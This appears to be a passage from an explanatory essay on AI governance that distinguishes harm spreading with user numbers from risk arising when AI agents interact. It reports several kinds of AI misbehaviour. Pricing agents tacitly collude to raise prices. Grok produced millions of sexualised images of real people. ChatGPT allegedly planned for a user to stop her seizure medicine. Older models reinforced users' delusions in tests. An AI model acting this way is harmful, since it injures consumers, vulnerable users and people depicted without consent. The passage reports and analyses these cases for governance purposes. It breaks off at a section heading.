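# Technology proliferation and multi-agent risk in AI governance: where one ends and the other begins

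## The question and the terms it uses

In AI governance, technology proliferation and multi-agent risk are two ways harm from AI can grow. Technology proliferation is the spread of a technology to more users, with harm arising separately in each use. Multi-agent risk arises when AI agents (systems that plan and act with limited human direction) affect one another. The difference matters to regulators because a rule that covers one product and one company at a time may address proliferation but not the interactions between agents.

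### Two cases

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice, such as the wrong dose of a medicine, to one in every 10,000 of its users each year (an invented figure). About 100 people a year would get such advice if it had a million users, and about 200 if it had two million. One user's bad answer doesn't affect the next user's, so doubling the users only doubles the harm. A regulator that wants to reduce the number also knows to address the company that built the chatbot or the business that put it on its website. In Britain, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) makes firms accountable for what their AI agents do, even when a third party supplied the agents.

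Suppose two rival shops each tell an AI agent to set prices that maximise profit. One agent raises a price by a dollar. The other matches the new price instead of undercutting it, and both prices keep climbing. Nobody has told the agents to collude, and they have exchanged no messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) uses a similar example. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) demonstrates the effect in simulated markets, but *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) finds that it depends on how sellers deploy the agents. Natalie Harsdorf, the head of Austria's competition authority, told a Vienna conference that price-fixing by AI agents or algorithms was already an issue in the United States (*Neue Gefahr*,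 trend, 2026).

A single pricing agent with no rival to respond to causes none of this harm, so the harm first appears when a second agent is added and can't be predicted by doubling the harm from one. Older pricing software shows the same jump. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that in German markets of two or three petrol stations, margins rose only where all the stations had adopted the software. Going from two sellers to four could even shrink the harm, since both economic theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion gets harder to sustain as firms are added. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out, however, that most of the evidence concerns pairs of sellers.

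It is also unclear whom a regulator should address. Each agent, examined alone, is doing what a pricing tool is meant to do. The law firm Linklaters notes in *Agentic AI* that the main British prohibition on collusion applies only to an agreement or concerted practice between firms, and that purely parallel pricing without one is not itself unlawful. The competition regulator, the CMA, explains in *AI and collusion* (2026) that it may still be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation, without having to establish whether the businesses reached any common understanding. Such an investigation examines the market as a whole.

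### Agents, systems and rules

An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans, acts through tools and adjusts to the results, with limited human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the Gradient Institute report that the Australian department commissioned and summarised, describes a loop in which the system plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The report counts a system as an agent only if it has this loop, so a chatbot that only answers questions may not be one. It uses "plans" as shorthand for a pattern of output and disclaims any suggestion of humanlike understanding. Proliferation can happen to any technology, whether or not it is an agent.

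A *multi-agent system* is two or more agents, each able to affect what another does or knows. They can do this through direct messages, a file they both read and write, or prices on a public website, as two pricing agents do. A million copies of a chatbot that never affect one another are not a multi-agent system.

*Multi-agent risk* is risk that is caused or changed by agents affecting one another. "Changed" covers cases in which one agent makes an ordinary mistake and others pass it on or enlarge it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the fullest survey of the subject, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. Their test is based on the mechanism, not on how fast the harm grows.

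Multi-agent risk is a fairly new category. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, sorted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and found multi-agent risks in only 7% of the frameworks. Their taxonomy gives these risks a separate heading. The chatbot's bad advice would instead fall under exposure to harmful content or under overreliance and unsafe use.

*Single-agent governance* means the rules, tests and liability that apply to one model or system and to its provider (the organisation that supplies it) or deployer (the organisation that uses it). Examples include testing a chatbot before release and the British guidance on responsibility for one's own agents. *Multi-agent rules* govern the interaction between agents, or the environment they share. For example, a marketplace might require all participating firms to hand over monitoring data, then search the combined record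 for synchronised price changes and halt trading when it finds them. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists controls of this kind, which no firm could run by looking only at its own agent.

Two related terms cause confusion. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents and "AI agent" for a single agent. Others do not follow this distinction. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, for instance, appears in Reid and colleagues' list of guidance on single agents. The second term is "singular governance", which Reid and colleagues use for an arrangement in which one organisation controls every agent in a system. That organisation may run fifty agents, and if they confuse one another, the resulting failures are multi-agent failures even though only one organisation is answerable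 for them.

### What the number counts

H(n) is the expected total harm when n users or agents are active. Harm is *proportional* when H(n) = r × n, where r is a constant harm rate per user or per agent, and *superlinear* when doubling n more than doubles H(n). The letter n can stand for several quantities, which need not grow together.

It might count users, or running copies of a model. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances, and Reid and colleagues treat each running instance as an agent with its own context. Suppose 100 programmers each use a coding assistant that starts four helper agents to work on parts of a task. There are then 100 users, 500 agents and perhaps one underlying model. If a software update has each assistant start nine helpers instead, the number of agents doubles to 1,000. If every agent has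 the same small risk of deleting the wrong file, whatever the others do, the expected harm doubles too. A plot of harm against users would show this increase even though the number of users hadn't changed.

An analyst could also count contacts between agents. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten agents make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. If each pair has the same small chance of a harmful exchange, the harm is proportional to the number of contacts, but it rises more than fourfold when the number of agents doubles. The same harm is therefore proportional or superlinear depending on whether the analyst counts contacts or agents. If each agent deals with only, say, six others, the number of contacts grows in proportion to the number of agents, and the harm is no longer superlinear in the number of agents.

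The same reasoning applies to the pricing agents. Suppose a town has two petrol stations whose agents keep prices high, and an identical town is too far away for anyone to drive there. Together, the two towns suffer twice the overcharge of one. The harm is as proportional as the chatbot's when counted by town, even though within each town it exists only because the two agents respond to each other.

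### The claim, and the two questions inside it

*Multi-Agent AI Risk Topology Framework*, a working paper of February 2026, separates technology proliferation from multi-agent risk mainly by how harm grows. If doubling the number of users doubles the harm, the paper classes the harm as technology proliferation and leaves it to existing single-agent governance. Its multi-agent framework covers only harm that grows faster than the number of agents or is new in kind. The paper gives a short formula for each class. It names no author, and it is useful as a compact statement of a position but is not evidence that the position is right.

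That position conflates the question of which category a risk belongs to with the question of whether the rules for that category are any good. The category depends on whether the harm requires a second agent. Judging the rules requires looking at institutions, including whether anybody measures the harm rate, who has the power to force it down, and how much total harm the public will tolerate.

The chatbot's bad advice is a clear case of proliferation, but a regulator can't infer from that whether current rules contain it. If a rule caps dangerous advice at one user in 10,000 per year, and the chatbot grows from a million users to a hundred million, the number of people who get dangerous advice each year can rise from 100 to 10,000 while the chatbot complies with the rule. The regulator would still have to decide whether that increase is acceptable.

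Specialists in multi-agent risk are mostly careful on this point. Hammond and colleagues exclude the safety of single advanced systems from their survey "while not diminishing its importance", and describe it as far from solved. Reid and colleagues treat single-agent failures as context, and warn that researchers often do not agree on how to address them or even how to gauge their frequency. Both groups treat the boundary as a division of labour. The working paper also claims that existing governance already has the other half under control, and that claim needs a separate argument.

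Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, dispute the assumption that safe individual models will combine into safe multi-agent behaviour, and the Australian department starts from the same premise. If they are right, single-agent rules are not enough for interacting agents. That does not imply that single-agent rules are enough for everything else, although this argument, which is common in the literature, can look like support for that claim.

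A risk can also be thoroughly multi-agent and still fall under existing law. If two shops agree to fix prices and have their agents carry out the plan, the British prohibition applies because the shops have made an agreement between firms. New multi-agent rules are needed only where an interaction causes harm that no existing rule covers.

### How much agents interacted in mid-2026

How urgent it is to draw the boundary depends partly on how often agents interact. Reid and colleagues give a snapshot from mid-2026, based on consultations with people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents. They thank ten people for these consultations, so the snapshot relies on a few informed insiders and is not a survey.

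Firms had several agents each but rarely designed them to work together. Reid and colleagues had yet to see an organisation deliberately link different agents across business functions through explicit protocols. The main exception was coding, where commercial tools start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel. Customer-facing agents had narrow jobs, such as extracting data from submitted documents or answering queries from a handbook. Where a firm used several in sequence, one typically handed the whole case to the next, and often only one was active at a time, which leaves little room for agents to misunderstand each other.

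Agents can also interact without anyone planning it. Reid and colleagues write that productivity agents working for different people in the same organisation may encounter each other through shared documents, calendars or codebases. The department's summary makes the stronger claim that agents are "increasingly" interacting, but gives no figure. Consumer agents are another source of unplanned contact. A private person can start one without consulting a risk or compliance department, and such agents were beginning to use companies' customer services. A company that has deployed only one agent, and tested it thoroughly on human customers, can therefore become part of a multi-agent system when a customer uses an agent to contact it.

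## Harm that grows in proportion to the number of users

*Multi-Agent AI Risk Topology Framework* writes the formula for proportional harm, H(n) = r × n, as f(n) = n, which measures harm in units of r, the harm per user. The formula is correct only if r stays constant as n grows, and r can change even when agents don't affect one another.

### When the formula holds

Number the users from 1 to n. Let X₁ be the harm that the first user suffers in a year, X₂ the harm that the second suffers, and so on. The total is X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ. The expected value of a sum always equals the sum of the expected values, a rule that mathematicians call linearity of expectation, so

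H(n) = E[X₁] + E[X₂] + … + E[Xₙ].

If each user's expected harm is r, the total expected harm for n users is r × n. If r also stays the same when more people join, doubling the number of users doubles the total expected harm.

The derivation doesn't assume that the users' harms are independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update makes a budgeting assistant cost every user $100, and that users lose nothing otherwise. Each user's expected loss is still $1 a year, so the expected total is $1 million for a million users and $2 million for two million. The shared cause widens the spread of outcomes but doesn't change the average.

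The derivation assumes that a new user doesn't change the expected harm to existing users, and that new users have the same expected harm, on average, as existing ones. The first assumption can fail when there is interference, meaning that the outcome of one agent's use depends on which other agents are active or on what they do. For example, a pricing agent's effect on shoppers depends on whether the rival shop also uses one, so there is no fixed r to multiply by the number of users.

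These conditions guarantee proportional growth, but harm can grow proportionally without them, as it does across the two distant towns with colluding petrol stations. A regulator who finds that harm doubles when use doubles therefore can't conclude that the agents have no effect on one another.

### ChatGPT and conversations about suicide

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. This is the best-known figure that people scale up by number of users. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied it to roughly 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people a week. If weekly users grew by half to 1.2 billion and the rate stayed the same, the count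 would also grow by half, to 1.8 million.

This figure counts people who have such conversations, not people whom ChatGPT harms. Many of them would have had the same thoughts without a chatbot, and its reply might help them, make things worse or make no difference. To estimate harm, an analyst would also need to know how often replies are bad and how often a bad reply leaves the person worse off. OpenAI estimated that a new model and additional safeguards had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its own policy by 65%, but it published no absolute rate for ordinary traffic and no estimate of how often such responses led to injury or death.

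Nobody can calculate a rate of harm per user from reported deaths, because there is no way to know what share of all cases reached a newspaper or a court. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, the Wall Street Journal reported in October 2026 on at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting after extended ChatGPT conversations, and on at least 13 lawsuits over GPT-4o, an older model. Such reports also don't establish that the chatbot caused the deaths.

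Even the 0.15% figure is uncertain. OpenAI cautioned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly, and a detector that catches enough real cases will also raise false alarms. If the true rate were 0.10%, and the detector caught every real case but wrongly flagged another 0.05% of users, the measured rate would be 0.15%. At 800 million users, the error would be 400,000 people, two-thirds of the increase that the formula predicts from growth to 1.2 billion users.

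OpenAI has published newer user counts but apparently no newer rate. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million in February. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported better results on internal safety tests in May. Neither includes a new measurement of the rate. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, the company's first report on teenagers covers time spent and the use of features.

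NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculated its August figure of over 1.35 million people a week by multiplying the October 2025 rate by 900 million users. The apparent rise from 1.2 million assumes that the rate stayed the same, so it can't be evidence that it did.

Harm may not grow in proportion to the number of users. In *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, Thubron cites a company figure that people send around 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. If each message carries some risk, harm per user rises as accounts age, even if nobody new joins.

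### Catastrophes that might happen once

An expected total is a sensible measure for bad advice, which can happen thousands of times a year. For a disaster so large that one would be too many, a regulator will also want the chance that it happens at all. Suppose each user has an independent chance p of causing such a disaster in a given year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one disaster is

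1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table takes p to be one in a million, an invented figure.

| Users (n) | Expected number of disasters (np) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 200,000 | 0.2 | 18.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 2,000,000 | 2 | 86.5% |
| 5,000,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

If each of n users independently has a probability p of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is close to np while np is small, and it nearly doubles when the number of users doubles. Later it levels off, but this isn't reassuring, because it does so only as a disaster becomes almost certain. If disasters can recur and each does the same damage, expected harm stays proportional to n. It levels off along with the probability only if the first disaster leaves nothing for a second to destroy.

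The formula for the chance of at least one disaster assumes that disasters are independent across users, while the formula for expected harm does not. In the extreme case, a hidden flaw has a one-in-a-million chance of existing, and if it exists, every user triggers a disaster. With a million users, the expected number of disasters is still one, but the chance of at least one is one in a million instead of 63%.

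Estimating p is the harder problem. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) decline to estimate a probability of extinction and argue that it needs a separate analysis from severe disruption. That analysis has to show how an initial failure would spread, why intervention would fail, and why survivors could not adapt or recover, and evidence for one step doesn't establish the others. A regulator therefore can't estimate p by extrapolating from counts of ordinary accidents.

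To keep the yearly chance of a disaster below 1% with 100 million users, the chance of a disaster per user per year (p) must be under about one in 10 billion. Testing won't establish that p is this low. A developer who simulated a million user-years and saw no disaster could rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of p above about three in a million.

### How the harm rate changes without any contact

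The chatbot in the earlier example gives dangerous advice to one user in 10,000 each year. Its first million users are mostly office workers who check what it tells them, and 100 of them get dangerous advice. The second million includes many people who are ill and ask it about medicines, so the rate among them is four in 10,000, or 400 people. Doubling the number of users has multiplied the harm by five, from 100 people to 500, although no user has affected another.

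If the cautious people had joined second, total harm would have risen from 400 to 500, an increase of only a quarter. H(n) therefore depends on the order in which people join as well as on how many do. An analyst can account for this by giving each group its own term, with harm proportional to the number of users in that group, but this requires data on who the users are.

This result is awkward for the working paper's boundary. The paper's formula for superlinear harm, f(n) > n, puts the chatbot with the ill newcomers in the multi-agent framework, but rules about interactions between agents wouldn't reduce its harm because there are no such interactions.

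Safeguards can lower the rate of harm per user. If that rate falls in line with the 65% cut in substandard replies that OpenAI reported, total harm would fall by nearly half even as the number of users grew from 800 million to 1.2 billion (1.5 × 0.35 ≈ 0.53). The number of users would have to grow almost threefold to cancel the improvement. Growth may also help reduce harm, since a company with more users sees more failures to learn from. OpenAI lists data from real-world conversations among the tools it uses to identify where risks emerge.

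Independent testing also found improvement in newer models. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 AI model variants. In August 2026 it reported that the newest models reinforced delusions and mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these percentages do not measure how often the public is harmed. Transluce also tested the older models through the developer interface because the consumer versions were no longer available.

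Safeguards don't always improve, though. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026, and found that some protections got worse. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI replied that the testing did not accurately reflect its safeguards, because parental alerts can take hours to become active. The testers answered that some of their accounts had been linked long enough for the alerts to be active. A product update can therefore raise or lower r, whatever happens to n.

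Harm can also level off as the number of users grows. Suppose 1,000 people in a town would believe a fake call from their bank, and each can lose their savings only once. A fraudster with an AI voice tool reaches 100 of them, chosen at random. If ten fraudsters work separately, each person has a 90% chance of escaping any one of them, so the expected number robbed is 1,000 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 650, compared with 1,000 if no victims overlapped. Twenty fraudsters would rob about 880. Each fraudster's takings depend on whom the others have already robbed, even though the fraudsters never meet. This is interference by the definition above, and here it makes total harm grow more slowly than the number of users.

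Across a whole country, a few hundred fraudsters with tens of millions of possible victims will seldom call the same person, so the overlap might be negligible and losses nearly proportional to the number of fraudsters.

### The Grok images

Non-consensual sexual images seem at first to be a clear example of proportional harm, since each request produces a picture and each picture has a victim. The largest episode so far involved Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's public account on the social network X to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results for anyone to see.

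Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Using two AI models and a manual check of some posts, they estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 images at random and estimated that 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children. Its definition included swimwear, so the figure doesn't measure nudity alone. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day. The other leading sites for such images produced a combined 79 an hour, according to TechSpot.

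Output therefore rose about fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next. The figures don't show whether it rose in proportion to the number of users, because they don't include how many people made requests. There might have been fourteen times as many users, or the same users might have requested fourteen times as many images. X's head of product reported record engagement in early January but gave no count of Grok's users. There is also no estimate of what share of the earlier period's images were sexualised, so the number of harmful images could have grown by more or less than fourteenfold.

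Here too, whether the harm is proportional depends on whom n counts. If n is only the people who asked for a sexualised picture, the harm is close to proportional almost by definition, but if n is everyone on X, the harm per user jumped within days. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) cites industry watchdogs who say that Grok brought this abuse from the darker corners of the internet onto a mainstream platform. People who seek out a specialist site are probably more determined than people who come across a free tool in their feed, so the average newcomer might make fewer images than the old users did, even as the total rises sharply.

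The users also influenced one another. Conger and colleagues trace the surge of interest to a December 31 post in which Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Each picture that Grok then posted publicly could show other users what to ask for. The harm therefore did not meet the definition of proliferation, which requires harm to arise separately in each use, although there was only one AI system and no agent was responding to another. One company could still remedy the problem. X restricted image creation to paying users on January 8, and the number of images fell significantly.

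Counts after that date are harder to interpret because a fall in public posts may partly reflect a move to private use. Conger and colleagues note that X's restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual content in private. The OECD incident entry *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) records that Reuters found Grok still producing such images.

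To show proportional growth, xAI or an outside researcher with access to its records would need the number of people making requests, the images per person and the number of distinct victims at several sizes of user base. The safeguards would have to stay the same throughout, and the sizes would have to differ a lot. If harm grew as n to the power 1.1, where n is the number of users, doubling the users would multiply harm by 2.14 instead of 2, and ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. A tenfold increase would multiply it by 12.6 instead of 10, which is easier to detect. A launch that reached some countries months before others would help separate the effect of more users from the effect of a viral post.

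The test would be easier for ChatGPT, since OpenAI already has a detector and a figure from 2025. The company warns that its tools evolve and that later measurements may not be comparable. It could address this by running both the old and new detectors on a recent week and publishing separate rates by the year users joined.

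## Whether rules for single AI systems can handle proportional harm

If harm grows in proportion to the number of users, a regulator can hold it down by making one company hold down the harm rate. *Multi-Agent AI Risk Topology Framework* relies on this intuition when it leaves such harm to existing single-agent governance. A full argument for doing so needs four premises:

1. Total harm equals the harm rate times the number of users.
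2. Somebody can learn the rate before release or soon after it.
3. Somebody who is able to lower the rate has a duty to do so.
4. That duty grows stricter as users multiply.

If all four conditions hold, the rules lower the rate of harm per user as a product spreads, and total harm can stay tolerable. But it matters how much stricter the rules become. If the number of users doubles, the duty must be strict enough to halve the rate to keep total harm from rising.

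Total harm is, by definition, the average harm per user times the number of users. This holds even when the average changes because a different kind of person joins or the company updates the product. The regulator just can't forecast harm by multiplying last year's rate by next year's users, and has to measure the rate again. For the two pricing agents, though, a duty on one shop doesn't fully control the rate, because the rate depends on both.

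### What testing can show before release

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 simulated conversations, each standing for one user's week, and none contains a dangerous answer. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure can easily miss 10,000 trials. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. At any higher rate, the developer would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.03%. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three, because the limit is about 3 divided by the number of clean trials. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3.)

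A rate of 0.03% sounds small, but among 1.2 billion weekly users it would mean 360,000 people a week.

| Trials with no failure | Highest rate not ruled out | People a week among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.6 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 360,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,600 |
| 36 million | 0.000008% | 100 |

The clean result is consistent with 360,000 people getting a dangerous answer, but also with nobody getting one. If the developer sees a single failure in the 10,000 trials, the upper limit rises to about 0.047%, or roughly 570,000 people. The number of trials needed also grows in proportion to the number of users. A developer who wants to rule out more than 100 cases a week needs 36 million clean trials for 1.2 billion users and 72 million for 2.4 billion.

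Published tests are much smaller. Transluce ran about 650 simulated conversations per model variant, so finding no failures in one variant would have ruled out only failure rates above about 0.5%.

A developer can do far better by testing with simulated users who are most at risk. By OpenAI's 0.15% estimate, about 1.8 million of 1.2 billion weekly users would show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the developer runs all 10,000 trials with simulated users of this kind and sees no failure, the 0.03% limit applies to those 1.8 million people instead of to everyone. The same number of trials then reduces the uncertainty from 360,000 people to 540, provided that the simulated users behave like real ones.

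Trials work only for dangers that somebody has thought of. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, they allege that ChatGPT at first recommended medical supervision but then devised a plan for her to stop taking her seizure medicine. The allegations are unproven, and the medical findings don't establish that ChatGPT caused her death. But a developer who tested only conversations with suicidal users would not have learned how the system handles conversations like hers.

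### What monitoring can add after release

Once a product is in use, a large user base makes it easier to measure how often faults occur. If 0.03% of users get a dangerous answer each week, a random sample of 100,000 users will contain about 30 of them. A provider that hosts its own model can draw such a sample within days, if it can reliably recognise a dangerous answer. It can also give a new version to 1% of its users first. A fault at this rate would then reach 3,600 people in the first week instead of 360,000, and a sample of the same size from that group would be just as likely to reveal it.

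A reviewer with access to every message in the conversation logs could have seen the advice but not its outcome. Wan's last recorded message was on February 11, and according to the complaint, the medical examiner estimated that she died the following day.

Incident reporting can fill part of this gap. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the authorities, and the Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death that an AI system led to only indirectly. But somebody still has to notice the link between the death and the chatbot, so incident counts have the same weakness as lawsuit counts. They can alert a regulator to a kind of harm that testers missed, but they can't establish the rate at which it occurs.

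California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, enacted in 2025, requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. A rise in that number could mean that more users are in distress, that operators have become better at detecting distress, or that more people are using the product. Dividing by the number of users would rule out only the last explanation.

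The provider of a hosted product with many users can therefore learn the rate when the danger is known, though perhaps not until some people have been harmed. Outsiders have a harder time because they depend on what the provider chooses to publish. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, may change this for ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that vetted researchers will be able to request data to study systemic risks and assess whether OpenAI's countermeasures are adequate.

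### Who is able to lower the rate

A provider that hosts its own model can correct it for everyone at once. OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, the model Wan used, and removed it from ChatGPT on February 13 without users having to install anything. But a provider may not use this control in time, and the removal came a day after Wan's estimated death. It also didn't reach every copy OpenAI hosted, since Transluce could still test GPT-4o through the developer interface.

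Open weights weaken this control much more, because anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and run a copy on a computer the developer doesn't control. The developer can release a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it, and a user with some technical skill can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards.

Suppose a safer version cuts the harm rate by 65%. If the provider hosts the model, total harm falls by 65%. If the weights are open and users who cause 30% of the harm switch to the safer version, total harm falls by only about 20% (0.30 × 0.65). The switchers' share of the harm may be smaller, because people who want a model for fraud or abusive images have the least reason to switch. If that share is 10%, total harm falls by only 6.5%.

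A defender of existing rules can answer that somebody still controls many of these copies, since people often use an open-weight model through a company that hosts it. A regulator can put the duty on that company. It can also require more testing before release, because the developer can't take the model back. These answers are reasonable for commercial services, but they do little about a person who runs an altered copy at home, and the rule of three limits how much the extra testing can prove.

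Many small deployers create a different difficulty. Suppose 20,000 firms each offer a health chatbot to 5,000 people, for a total of 100 million users. If the chatbots give dangerous advice to one user in 10,000 each year, about 10,000 people a year are affected. But each firm would average only half a case a year, and about 61% would have none. Most firms could truthfully report no incidents to a regulator, and a rule that applied only above a million users would exempt all 20,000.

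A regulator could pool the reports, as long as each firm names the model behind its chatbot. If all 20,000 firms rent the same hosted model, its provider can correct it once for all of them. If each runs its own copy of an open-weight model, the regulator could still find the problem from the pooled reports, but each firm would have to fix its own copy.

### Whether anyone has a duty to lower it

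A company may be able to lower a harm rate without being legally required to. In the United States, people who say that chatbots injured them or their relatives mostly rely on ordinary liability law. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes this as applying familiar doctrines to a novel situation. Under strict product liability, a seller pays for harm from a defective product even if the seller was careful. Under negligence, the injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. In both cases, the person must also show that the chatbot caused the harm.

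Courts have let such cases proceed but have said little about how to decide them. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most claims to go forward against Character Technologies, whose chatbots a family blamed for a teenager's suicide (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). The judge left open whether the chatbot was a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the case settled before the court reached the merits, and that courts had not adopted any general theory of duty or defect for generative AI.

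The largest group of cases is in San Francisco. At the end of January 2026, a judge ordered that 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over mental health harms and suicides be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts 12, and says five of the eight cases in the plaintiffs' motion were wrongful-death claims. In August, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that the court had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. By December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) in The San Francisco Focal, a small local outlet. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over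 Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

In one of the earliest of these cases, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025 and called ChatGPT a defective product. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denied causing the death, blamed improper use and pointed to terms of service that forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. The family's lawyer replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in the very way its makers programmed it to act.

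If OpenAI's misuse defence succeeds, the company will be liable for less harm than occurs. Under that defence, people who ask a chatbot about suicide would be breaking the terms of service, but they are also the users for whom a bad reply is most dangerous. Harm to them counts fully in H(n), whether or not the company is liable for it.

OpenAI has raised other objections in lawsuits over mass shootings. It argued in a Florida federal court that ChatGPT can't count as a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A month later, in suits over a Canadian shooting, it argued that it doesn't share a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a credible threat (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). If the courts accept both arguments, plaintiffs could still claim negligence, but they would have to establish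 what reasonable care means for a chatbot, with few precedents.

In April 2026, OpenAI lost a procedural dispute and had to defend a federal lawsuit over a murder-suicide because a related state case didn't displace it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). The ruling doesn't indicate whether the claims have merit.

States have also sued OpenAI, first Florida in June 2026 and then eight attorneys general on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists dangerous medical advice among the harms in the new complaints, which makes them a close real-world match for the example of a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of medicine. But the main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they weren't. A court could find for the states on that charge without deciding how low the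 rate of bad advice has to be. OpenAI might then comply partly by changing what it tells parents.

Lawsuits can change a company's behavior before any verdict. Thubron credits the Raine case with several changes at OpenAI, including barring ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, but adds that the company relaxed its restrictions on mental health topics a month later. A company that makes changes under the threat of liability can reverse them when the threat looks smaller or users complain.

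Legislators can settle the question of duty more directly, and California has done so for one kind of harm. SB 243, as enacted, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not to bots used only for customer service. An operator must have and publish a protocol to keep its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to a crisis service. It must do more for users it knows are minors, including reminding them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

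The California law answers the objection that nobody owes a duty, but only for the subject it covers. A chatbot could comply fully with the protocol on suicide and still give a lonely user the wrong dose of a medicine. Wan's parents had to rely on other legal grounds, and they accuse OpenAI of, among other things, practising medicine without a licence. They are trying to apply sector-specific rules, which legislators wrote for human doctors, to a software company. The annual reports also will not show whether SB 243 has lowered the harm rate, because they will count referrals instead of injuries.

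### Whether the duty grows with the number of users

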